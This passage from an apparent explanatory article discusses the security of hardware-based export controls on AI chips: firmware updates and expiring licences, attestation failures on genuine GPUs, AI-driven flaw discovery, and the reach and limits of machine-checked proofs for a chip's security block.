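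The maker can repair a feature implemented in firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), which describes an earlier design of Petrie's, estimates that within a year, a firmware update could add expiring licences to existing chips that have common security features. Public documents suggest that the H100 has those features. Petrie later acknowledged that sophisticated physical attacks on a single weak point could defeat firmware designs, so the newer design spreads its checks across the chip.

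Repairs also need the owner's cooperation. A smuggler has no reason to install an update that closes a security hole he can use, unless the chip needs the update to obtain its next licence. Honest owners would have to restart machines and risk faulty updates. The update key would also need as much protection as the switch.

Even a well-protected system can flag a healthy chip as suspicious. NVIDIA warned that some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, could fail attestation with certain driver versions after a permanent memory repair, even though the GPUs were genuine and worked normally. If failing attestation had automatically shut them down, their owners would have lost working machines because of routine maintenance.

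### Cheaper flaws and cheaper proofs

AI has made finding flaws much cheaper. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

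Before manufacture, a chipmaker can search its design for flaws with the same AI models an attacker would use. Afterward, it can still repair firmware but not circuits, while attackers can try newer models on both. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware designed from 2027 might not be widespread until the early or middle 2030s. Attackers would then have far more capable AI than the designers could have used to test it. The chip's cryptography would face the same risk. Petrie recommends using several different algorithms in each chip, so that a weakness in one would not defeat every security block.

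AI also helps designers, because models can now write machine-checked proofs, in which a computer verifies each step of an argument that a program or circuit meets its specification. Such proofs used to take a great deal of specialist work. The best-known example, for a small operating system kernel called seL4, took about 20 person-years. Petrie's security block is a good candidate for such a proof because it needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in a whole H100. A proof could establish that the circuit never accepts an unsigned licence. Proving a similar property of Nvidia's entire confidential computing system would be much harder.

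But a proof holds only if its assumptions do, and these normally include that the circuit works as drawn, that the factory built it correctly and that the signing key is secret. The first assumption fails if the chip's owner physically tampers with it, and the last fails if someone steals the key. Machine-written proofs will therefore do more to stop hackers from taking over an off switch than to stop smugglers from removing it.

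They also favour keeping any fixed component as small and simple as possible. Attestation needs little more than a protected key and a circuit that signs replies, and the maker can update the software around them. If attackers learned to forge the replies, officials could fall back on inspections while the maker worked on a repair. But the maker might have to replace the chips if attackers learned to operate an off switch built into a million of them.
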